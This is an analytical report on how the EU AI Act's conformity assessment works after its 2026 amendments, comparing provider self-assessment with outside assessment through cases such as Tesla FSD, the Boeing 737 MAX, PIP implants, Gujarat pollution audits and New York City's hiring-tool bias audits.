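Employment is one of those seven areas, so the hiring tool's provider must use internal control, even if no harmonised standard exists. The provider could still pay an outside firm to test the tool, but the firm's certificate would not replace the provider's own assessment.

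The provider might argue that the tool isn't high-risk. An Annex III system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't materially influence a decision. A program that converts CVs to a common format might qualify for this exemption, but one that determines which hundred of a thousand applications a recruiter reads almost certainly wouldn't. The provider also makes this judgement itself, but it has to document its reasons, show them to a national authority on request and register the system in an EU database.

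If the tool runs on another company's language model, the two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the tool's provider will get. Since the 2026 amendments, breaking this duty can lead to a fine.

A provider can also avoid the assessment by selling early. The Act's requirements won't apply to a system that is already on the market on 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble to the amendments, one unit on the market is enough to qualify, so a provider that sells a single copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without assessing it. Few AI products stay the same for long, but the provider will be the first to decide whether a change is significant. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

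#### A face recognition system

Suppose a company sells a system that picks out banned fans from a crowd entering a stadium, in a country where this is legal. The company may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue where standards are missing. Otherwise, a notified body must assess it. If the Commission has accepted a standard with a restriction, the notified body has to assess only the restricted part.

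This gives providers a good reason to follow the standards. The idea is presumably that a detailed standard leaves less to the assessor's judgement, so it matters less who the assessor is. But the provider also judges whether it has applied the standards fully, and nobody else has to check this before the system goes on sale.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, which comes close to a government pre-market review. However, a provider that has fully applied the standards can choose internal control instead, even for a police system.

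The Commission is responsible for the outside assessment when a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. But the Commission has to pass the work to a notified body, which the provider pays. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models themselves.

#### An AI medical device

Suppose another company sells software that looks for signs of cancer in lung scans. Medical device law already requires a notified body to assess most software of this kind. From August 2028, that assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements, so the company goes through one procedure and can keep one quality management system for both laws.

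A body with long experience of medical devices may know much more about clinical evidence than about training data. Under the amendments, bodies already designated under the older product laws can assess the AI requirements for now, as long as their designation covered certain points about independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, according to the version published in the EU's Official Journal.

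According to the preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months, so it would end six months before the duties for medical devices begin. But the binding article sets only a deadline for applying. A body that has applied in time can probably keep using the power while it waits for a decision, though the wording is unclear on this.

### When older law decides whether AI is high-risk

The lung-scan software is high-risk only because medical device law requires a third party to assess it. Under the Act's rule for products, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one and the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. If that law lets the manufacturer assess the product without a third party, the AI system isn't high-risk under this rule, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply.

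Jacobs and colleagues object that most of these laws sorted products into categories before anyone considered putting AI in them. A device may have been safe enough for self-assessment until its manufacturer put a learned model in control of it, but that change usually doesn't move the device to a higher category. According to the AI Act's own preamble, the older laws don't deal with risks specific to AI.

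Custom-made medical devices are the clearest example. Medical device law normally requires a notified body to assess devices in class III, the highest risk class, but exempts custom-made ones unless they are implants. Custom-made software that guides treatment decisions would be in class III if a mistake could kill the patient. Because it isn't an implant, no notified body has to assess it, so the AI Act doesn't treat it as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues think lawmakers probably didn't intend this, and call it a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction.

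The gap is probably small now. A custom-made device is one made to a written prescription for a particular patient, so software sold to many hospitals doesn't count. The gap could grow if AI makes it cheap to tailor software to individual patients.

#### What the notified body has to examine

Even when a product needs a notified body, the older laws often prescribe procedures that suit physical goods better than AI. For example, an airbag jacket for motorcyclists might use AI to decide when to inflate, and the law on protective equipment might require Module B followed by Module C. A notified body would then examine a sample jacket, and the manufacturer would make sure that every other jacket matches it. Under the original AI Act, the body would also have examined the AI's documentation, but not how the company deals with faults that riders report later.

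Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection like this is inconclusive if a system keeps learning or its behaviour is hard to explain. An assessor also needs to know how the company handles unexpected behaviour and has to return to check whether the company follows its own procedures.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed requiring notified bodies to assess the quality management system for every high-risk product. But the proposal would also have removed the requirement that they examine the AI system's documentation and their power to test the system. Some products go through Module H, in which the notified body reviews the manufacturer's procedures. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that, for these products, a body could have approved the manufacturer without examining the AI system at all.

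The final text of Article 43(3) closes both gaps. The notified body must assess the quality management system and examine the AI's documentation, with the same access to data and power to run tests as under Annex VII. It must also carry out periodic audits, so for the jacket it would now check whether the company follows up riders' reports.

These checks happen only if a notified body is involved, and some product laws, such as the one on toys, let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. Under the final text, manufacturers still have this option, provided they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. A literal reading of the Act had suggested that AI in such products was not high-risk, though Jacobs and colleagues thought it should be. The new wording seems to settle the argument, because it implies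 that a high-risk product can use the option.

The amendments leave the other gaps open. High-risk status for products still depends on the older laws, custom-made devices can still fall outside that status, and Annex VI still does not provide for surveillance by a third party.

The Omnibus largely removed machinery from the Act's scheme and placed it in a group of products, including cars and aircraft, whose own laws will incorporate the requirements for AI. The Commission must add these requirements to machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

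### A narrower "safety component"

The 2026 amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, because the old one was so unclear that too many systems might be classified as high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, automation or better performance doesn't count. In a lift, the definition would cover software that stops the doors from closing on someone, but not software that predicts where people will be waiting.

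A component counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. A lift's waiting-time software is therefore a safety component if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open. To classify the software correctly, the provider has to work out how it could fail, which means doing part of the hazard analysis before it knows whether the Act requires one. A provider that overlooks the hazard will probably also conclude that the system isn't high-risk.

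Another change excludes products that need a third-party assessment only because of risks that don't affect health or safety, such as some radio interference. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### Standards and assessors still to come

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties mainly because standards and national authorities were late. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* now announces the publication of the first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286:2026, which sets out what a provider's quality management system should contain. The hiring tool's provider could use it to organise the first check under Annex VI.

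EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, call it a harmonised standard, but the announcement of its publication mentions no citation.

Even if the quality management standard were cited, the stadium system's provider could not choose internal control. That option requires standards covering the Act's requirements for the AI system itself, such as risk management, data and accuracy, whereas the quality management system is a separate duty of the provider. The risk management standard, for instance, is still a draft. If the remaining standards aren't ready by December 2027 and the Commission issues no common specifications, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

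It isn't clear that there will be enough notified bodies. Member states have been able to designate them under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Bundesnetzagentur's page on the procedure doesn't list any that Germany has designated. Each designation also covers only certain kinds of AI. The 2026 amendments list 22 codes, some for areas of use and others for types of technology. To assess the stadium system, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for AI that processes images and video.

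The amendments should speed up designation a little, because a body that wants to work under several product laws now has to apply only once under the AI Act. VDE, a German testing and certification organisation, describes another forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, which should help notified bodies assess systems consistently.

### Why do most providers assess themselves?

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it argued that AI was changing quickly and that expertise in auditing it was only starting to develop. It expected thorough internal checks, combined with strong enforcement after sale, to be effective and reasonable. The preamble to the final Act adds that existing certifiers have experience in product safety, whereas systems such as hiring tools pose different risks. It presents limited outside assessment as suitable for an initial phase.

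There are reasonable arguments for self-assessment while the law is new. A certifier that knows how to test lifts may not know how to check whether a ranking tool treats people with career gaps fairly, and a poor certificate could make employers trust the tool more than they should. Self-assessment also spares small companies a fee and a possible wait of many months. But the argument that certifiers lack experience is partly circular, because they learn to assess hiring tools mainly by assessing them, and few will invest in this expertise while the law gives them no role.

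The obvious objection is that the provider has an interest in the result. The company that sells the hiring tool decides whether the tool is high-risk, how much risk is acceptable, whether its tests are good enough and whether an update requires a new assessment. Each decision may be defensible, but if the company leans slightly in its own favour every time, the overall assessment could be much weaker than any single decision would suggest.

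The lack of surveillance is probably the more serious problem for AI. The provider has to monitor its system after sale, but under internal control no outsider regularly checks that it does. Jacobs and colleagues warn that a system can become more biased over time, for example when it learns from decisions that its own outputs have influenced. This would happen with the hiring tool if the provider retrained it on recruiters' choices. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but they need a reason to investigate.

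Sending more systems to notified bodies wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because providers choose and pay these bodies. Other scholars have criticised this dependence, and some notified bodies have certified products that turned out to be dangerous. Unsurprisingly, people who work in accreditation see value in outside assessment, but their point about surveillance holds regardless of their profession.

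Critics also object to the standards on which both procedures rely. A right such as non-discrimination is hard to turn into a technical requirement, and critics question whether standards organisations work openly and democratically enough to do it. In 2025, the European Ombudsman opened a case on how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness in the adoption of AI standards.

The Commission can extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to hiring tools and other Annex III systems without a new law, although the Parliament or the Council could block the change. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Judging internal control will be much harder than counting notified bodies, because providers don't have to send their assessments to anyone unless an authority asks for them.

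## Self-certification and prior approval of cars and aircraft

Cars and aircraft show how self-assessment and outside approval work for products whose failures can quickly kill people. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while European authorities must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The US aviation regulator also approves aircraft in advance, but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. The AI Act leaves both cars and aircraft to their own product laws.

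| | US cars | EU cars | US aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the design | The manufacturer | A national authority, or a laboratory it has designated | The regulator, and employees of the manufacturer who act on its behalf |
| Who permits the sale | Nobody; the manufacturer certifies that the car complies | The authority, through a type approval | The regulator, through a type certificate |
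| What the regulator can do later | Test cars, investigate defects and order recalls | Demand data, order changes and withdraw the approval | Order changes or ground the fleet |

### Tesla's driver assistance in the United States

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, sets standards for things such as brakes, lights and crash protection. None of them tests how well software like FSD drives, so Tesla could put FSD in millions of cars without first showing NHTSA that it was safe.

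In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software may have failed. In the reviewed crashes, FSD did not recognise conditions such as glare, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. The true number may be higher, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented the company from identifying all such crashes consistently.

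The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and started work on an update the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In July 2026, five years after the 2021 change, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) for records of any tests it had done in poor visibility before or after the change. An approval authority would normally want those records before the first sale.

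An approval test might have missed the fault. Nine known crashes among millions of cars is a low rate, and a tester who simply drove around would probably never have seen one. But NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common, so an assessor with a decent list of hazards would have deliberately tested the car in those conditions.

A second investigation concerns more obvious mistakes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries, in which cars using FSD went through red lights, drove into oncoming lanes or committed other violations. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Self-certification worked roughly as intended here, since the regulator spotted a pattern in real use that a test elsewhere might have missed, but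 other road users were exposed to the danger in the meantime.

The manufacturer also decides which standards apply. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that they met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), but Tesla did not have to wait for the findings before starting service. One aim of the audit was to find out how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards didn't apply to such a car.

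### The same system before a European authority

In the EU, Tesla needed an authority's approval first, and it sought this from RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. In November 2025, RDW responded to a public Tesla post about FSD by saying that Tesla was expected to show in February 2026 that the system met the requirements. RDW approved the system in April 2026, and the approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands.

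RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work, in which the authority carried out over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe to data from recent Teslas without the system. It checked how Tesla had collected its data, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. Much of the evidence therefore came from the manufacturer, even under prior approval.

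By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", a phrase that RDW doesn't define. That record is reassuring about common faults but gives very little evidence about the risk of deaths, because at the American death rate in RAND's calculation, human drivers would drive about 150 million kilometres per death.

RDW also softened its conclusion. In April, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because the car continuously monitors the driver. In June, it replaced "safer than" with "at least as safe as".

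Outsiders can't check either claim. That month, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics which independent researchers consider misleading. The infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*). RDW may well be right, but it treats parts of the file as commercially sensitive, so the public has to trust it. The American system has the same weakness. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, found that Tesla had redacted its reasons from reports on two deadly crashes in which its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes.

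Other countries and road safety groups have also criticized the approval. The European Transport Safety Council argued in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that some functions appeared to go beyond even the forthcoming version of the international rules for such systems. A Swedish transport authority recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla made changes, mainly because of concerns about speeding, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026).

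The version that RDW first approved could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, reaching 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. In November, RDW approved a cap of 10%, or 55 km/h in the same zone (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Tesla had asked for the change, probably with the coming EU vote in mind. If so, the other countries brought about a restriction that RDW had not. RDW has also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which is less likely to make drivers think they can stop paying attention.

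On 15 December 2026, member states may vote on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving system across the EU, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval requires 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population. By mid-November, eleven countries had allowed the system, but they had only a little over 15% of the population (Loupia, *Tesla obtient un feu vert temporaire en Finlande*, 2026). France, which has about as many people as those eleven, will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

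### Are cars safer where an authority approves them first?

Official figures for 2023 show about 122 road deaths per million people in the United States and 46 per million in the EU. The gap can't be credited to type approval, because Americans also drive much further, use heavy vehicles more often, and have different roads, speed limits and drink-driving rules.

Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018) tried to remove such differences statistically in *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles*. Cars built to EU standards had a lower risk of serious injury in frontal and side crashes, while those built to US standards did better in rollovers. European mirrors seemed to prevent more lane-change crashes, and American headlamps made pedestrians easier to see.

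These results concern what the standards require, not who checks compliance. The US could adopt European crash tests and still let manufacturers certify their own cars. To isolate the effect of prior approval, researchers would need to compare similar cars, built to the same standards and driven on similar roads, that differ only in how compliance was checked. No published study seems to have done this.

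Crash records for FSD don't solve the problem either. RDW warns that the European and American versions use different software and are not comparable. This is a fair reason not to count American crashes against the Dutch approval, but it also means a better record in Europe could come from the software, the roads or the drivers.

Prior approval can also fail. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software reduced pollution during official tests and let it rise on the road. European authorities and the US Environmental Protection Agency had both approved the cars. The EPA certifies emissions before sale, although NHTSA doesn't do the same for safety. The fraud was discovered after independent researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road.

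### The Boeing 737 MAX

In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the approval but authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020), in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft*. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated unit.

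Two of the new aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. This triggered MCAS, an automated system that adjusts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the controls felt in certain steep manoeuvres.

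#### How Boeing classified the hazard

Aircraft engineers rate each failure by its worst likely effect, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Rating | Typical effect | Maximum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Once in 10 million flight hours |
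| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". This rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If such a sensor gave a false high reading once in 100,000 hours, it would just meet the limit for a major failure but exceed the limit for a catastrophic one by a factor of 10,000. If MCAS had needed two independent sensors to agree, both would have been wrong in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

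The rating depended on how pilots would respond. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the controls and correct the trim. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it never simulated the faulty sensor. In flight, the same fault also makes the control column shake and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews who crashed had to identify the problem amid several alarms.

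Boeing also assumed, as was common in the industry, that pilots would react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and called the result "catastrophic". The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

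Some crews could cope, but Boeing had assumed that almost all would. The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and its pilots, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. On the next flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly.

#### The design changed after the assessment

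Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only if the aircraft was under a high g-force, so a false sensor reading in steady flight could not have triggered it alone. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition.

Boeing considered the new version internally and kept the "major" rating. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its submissions. Information about MCAS was scattered across documents, so an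 FAA engineer could review one of them properly without seeing how the whole system had changed.

### What an outsider would have missed too

Some of these failures came directly from Boeing's interest in the result. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. According to the House committee, Boeing staff discussed in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and training, and one of the employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed with playing it down. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

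Delegation made this worse. The committee cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the responding employees who represented the FAA at Boeing said they perceived potential undue pressure. An FAA engineer in the same role could have raised a concern without going to a manager at the company whose aircraft was being delayed.

The assumption about pilots turned out to be wrong, but Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 report on the first crash, called it "consistent with current industry guidelines". An independent assessor who followed the same guidelines might well have accepted four seconds and the "major" rating. European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities also approved the MAX, but this is only weak evidence that outsiders shared the mistake, because those authorities relied heavily on the FAA's work.

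An outsider with full access would still have had a good chance of catching it. The 2012 result was in Boeing's records, and in 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Anyone who saw both would have had reason to ask for a simulator test with a faulty sensor and all the alarms it would trigger. A second assessor who received only Boeing's summary would not have had that reason.

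Driver assistance relies on a similar assumption about people. FSD depends on the driver to take over, and RDW views it favourably largely because its monitoring keeps drivers' eyes on the road. But an attentive driver also needs to know that something is wrong. NHTSA thinks drivers in the nine crashes in poor visibility may not have realised that the system could no longer detect hazards, or that they had to step in. A test of whether drivers are watching the road would not reveal that problem, whether the manufacturer or a regulator ran it.

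A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it can delegate the related safety findings. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and sets penalties for those that don't.

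## Whether outside assessors are more reliable than developers

The 737 MAX suggests that assessors on the developer's payroll can play down a serious hazard, and that an outsider who sees only the developer's summary might miss it too. A conflict of interest is therefore not enough to make the case for outside assessment. The full argument has four premises:

1. Developers gain by understating risk.
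2. Outsiders can get enough access and skill to find what developers miss or leave out.
3. The people who pay the outsiders don't bend their judgement.
4. The findings change what happens.

The argument depends on all four. An honest report protects no one if nobody acts on it, and a certificate from an assessor who barely examined the system may be worse than no certificate at all.

### Do developers gain by understating risk?

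A provider that reports how often its hiring tool rejects good applicants with career gaps will probably lose sales, and fixing the problem takes time. Some of the best evidence that commercial interests affect results comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and device studies with and without funding from the manufacturer. The sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. Their methods were no worse by the usual measures, so the difference probably came from less visible choices, such as what to compare a drug with. AI developers make many similar choices when they design a test.

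Developers also have good reason to want accurate tests, because a company that understates risk and ships a dangerous product may face lawsuits, recalls and lost customers. This incentive is strongest when people can trace the harm to the company. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that software gave her a low ranking, let alone why, so the provider of the hiring tool has little to fear from her. A company may also want accurate results for itself while giving outsiders a milder version.

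### Access, skill and the PIP implants

Outside assessors can fail to use their legal powers to inspect. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. For years, PIP secretly filled implants with undeclared silicone gel. In 2010, French authorities established that the gel was industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards. The scandal affected about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), and a British report found that PIP implants ruptured at twice the rate of others.

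TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). The law already allowed it to arrive unannounced, carry out tests and demand relevant information.

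In 2021, a French appeals court said that TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel that PIP bought and the number of implants it made. Checking the invoices might have been enough to find it. For example, if a company bought enough gel for 3,000 implants but sold 10,000, an assessor could tell that something was wrong without laboratory tests.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. This is somewhat circular, since an assessor that never reads the records is unlikely to find such evidence.

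French courts have been stricter about what counts as diligence. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) that a notified body that has warning signs must check the devices or the purchase records, or visit unannounced. In 2024, the same court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made such inspections, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

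TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP deceived it with extensive false paperwork, and that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. French criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. The company's defence may be fair, but it means that patients could learn very little from the certificate about what was inside the implants.

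EU law has since made unannounced visits to device makers compulsory. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting them to cases with a specific cause, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Notified bodies protested in an open letter in July 2026. Their German trade association, TÜV-Verband, warns in its statement *Medizinprodukte* that many defects would come to light only after somebody became suspicious or patients had been hurt. The association's members earn money from these visits, but PIP is a good example of what it fears.

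An AI developer could similarly mislead an assessor by submitting a model with stricter safeguards than the one it sells. The assessor would need to test the live product unannounced to find out.

Access also doesn't help much if nobody knows how to interpret the results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. This is a serious objection to safety certificates, but a weaker one to outside testing in general, which can still expose faults.

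### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best evidence on how payment affects assessors comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the regulator to test whether auditors would report more honestly if the factories no longer chose and paid them.

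The old audit system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

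The researchers took 473 plants, most of them textile factories, and randomly assigned 233 to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The rest stayed in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed rate averaging 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Nobody | Independent engineers, who repeated a random 20% soon afterwards |
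| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate third of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate |

The researchers also had engineers take independent readings at plants in the old system to check the auditors' reports. For particulate matter (soot and dust), the auditors reported that 7% of these plants broke the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors placed nearly three quarters of the plants in a range just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%.

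Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, from 29% of readings to about 6%. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that they reported more accurately at plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore didn't come from better auditors. But the new reports still placed too many plants just under the limit.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, and water pollution fell much more than air pollution. The extra auditing and checking cost about $580 per plant a year. The researchers valued the cleaner air and water at roughly $7,275 per plant, based on pollution taxes in China and Colombia, but considered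 both figures too uncertain to prove a net benefit.

In Gujarat, a good reputation seems to have hurt auditors' business. Many of the auditors whom the regulator rated most highly told the researchers that they had cut back or closed their auditing work because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit. This weakens the usual reply to worries about payment, which is that auditors need a good reputation to stay in business.

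How far the result applies to AI is less clear. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Pollution also has a true value that a second engineer can measure a few days later, whereas two competent teams may disagree about what a test of a chatbot means. The researchers expected less misreporting at larger plants, which universities and similar institutions audit, because those auditors are mostly non-profit and care more about their reputation. Some AI assessors are more like these institutions than like a small firm selling cheap audits.

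#### Pressure without a bribe

Assessors of AI models also face pressure to please developers, though it is subtler. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, calls for assessors inside AI companies to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. It also rules out ownership by the companies and other significant business with them. These rules would stop a developer from openly buying a good result. But an assessor who hopes to be invited back can guess which findings the developer would like, and may favour them without any agreement to do so.

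*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how staff move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them, and reports that many of those organisations depend on a connected group of donors. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises the forum's detailed independence standard because the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and because the standard can't prevent a developer from using future access as leverage. These ties create an opportunity for bias, but showing that a particular evaluation was biased takes further evidence, as in Gujarat, where the proof came only when somebody repeated the measurements.

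Some assessors depend on developers less than others. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood writes that losing official relationships with AI developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to the group. But an organisation that can manage without access may also have less of it, and so may find less.

### When findings change nothing

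In a second experiment in Gujarat, the same researchers roughly doubled the number of government inspections at a random half of a larger group of plants. The regulator sent these plants more than twice as many citations, and more warnings of closure. But it didn't impose significantly more costly penalties, and in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

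The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, and it may already have known who they were. More information about the other plants led to more letters. According to the HKS Case Program (2016), which publishes teaching cases at Harvard, plant owners made a similar complaint in 2005, when they sued to end the audits on the grounds that the regulator had never acted on the reports. The owners had an obvious interest in winning, but the regulator agreed that the reports were of little use for enforcement.

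#### New York City's bias audits

A 2021 New York City law, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use an AI hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an "impact ratio", the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants are women, and the tool selects 32 women and 68 men. It has selected 8% of the women and 11.3% of the men, so the ratio for women is 0.71. The employer must publish this figure, but the city's law sets no minimum and doesn't require the employer to fix the tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it might detect some effects of career gaps on women but would not identify the cause.

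For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and notices to job applicants required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

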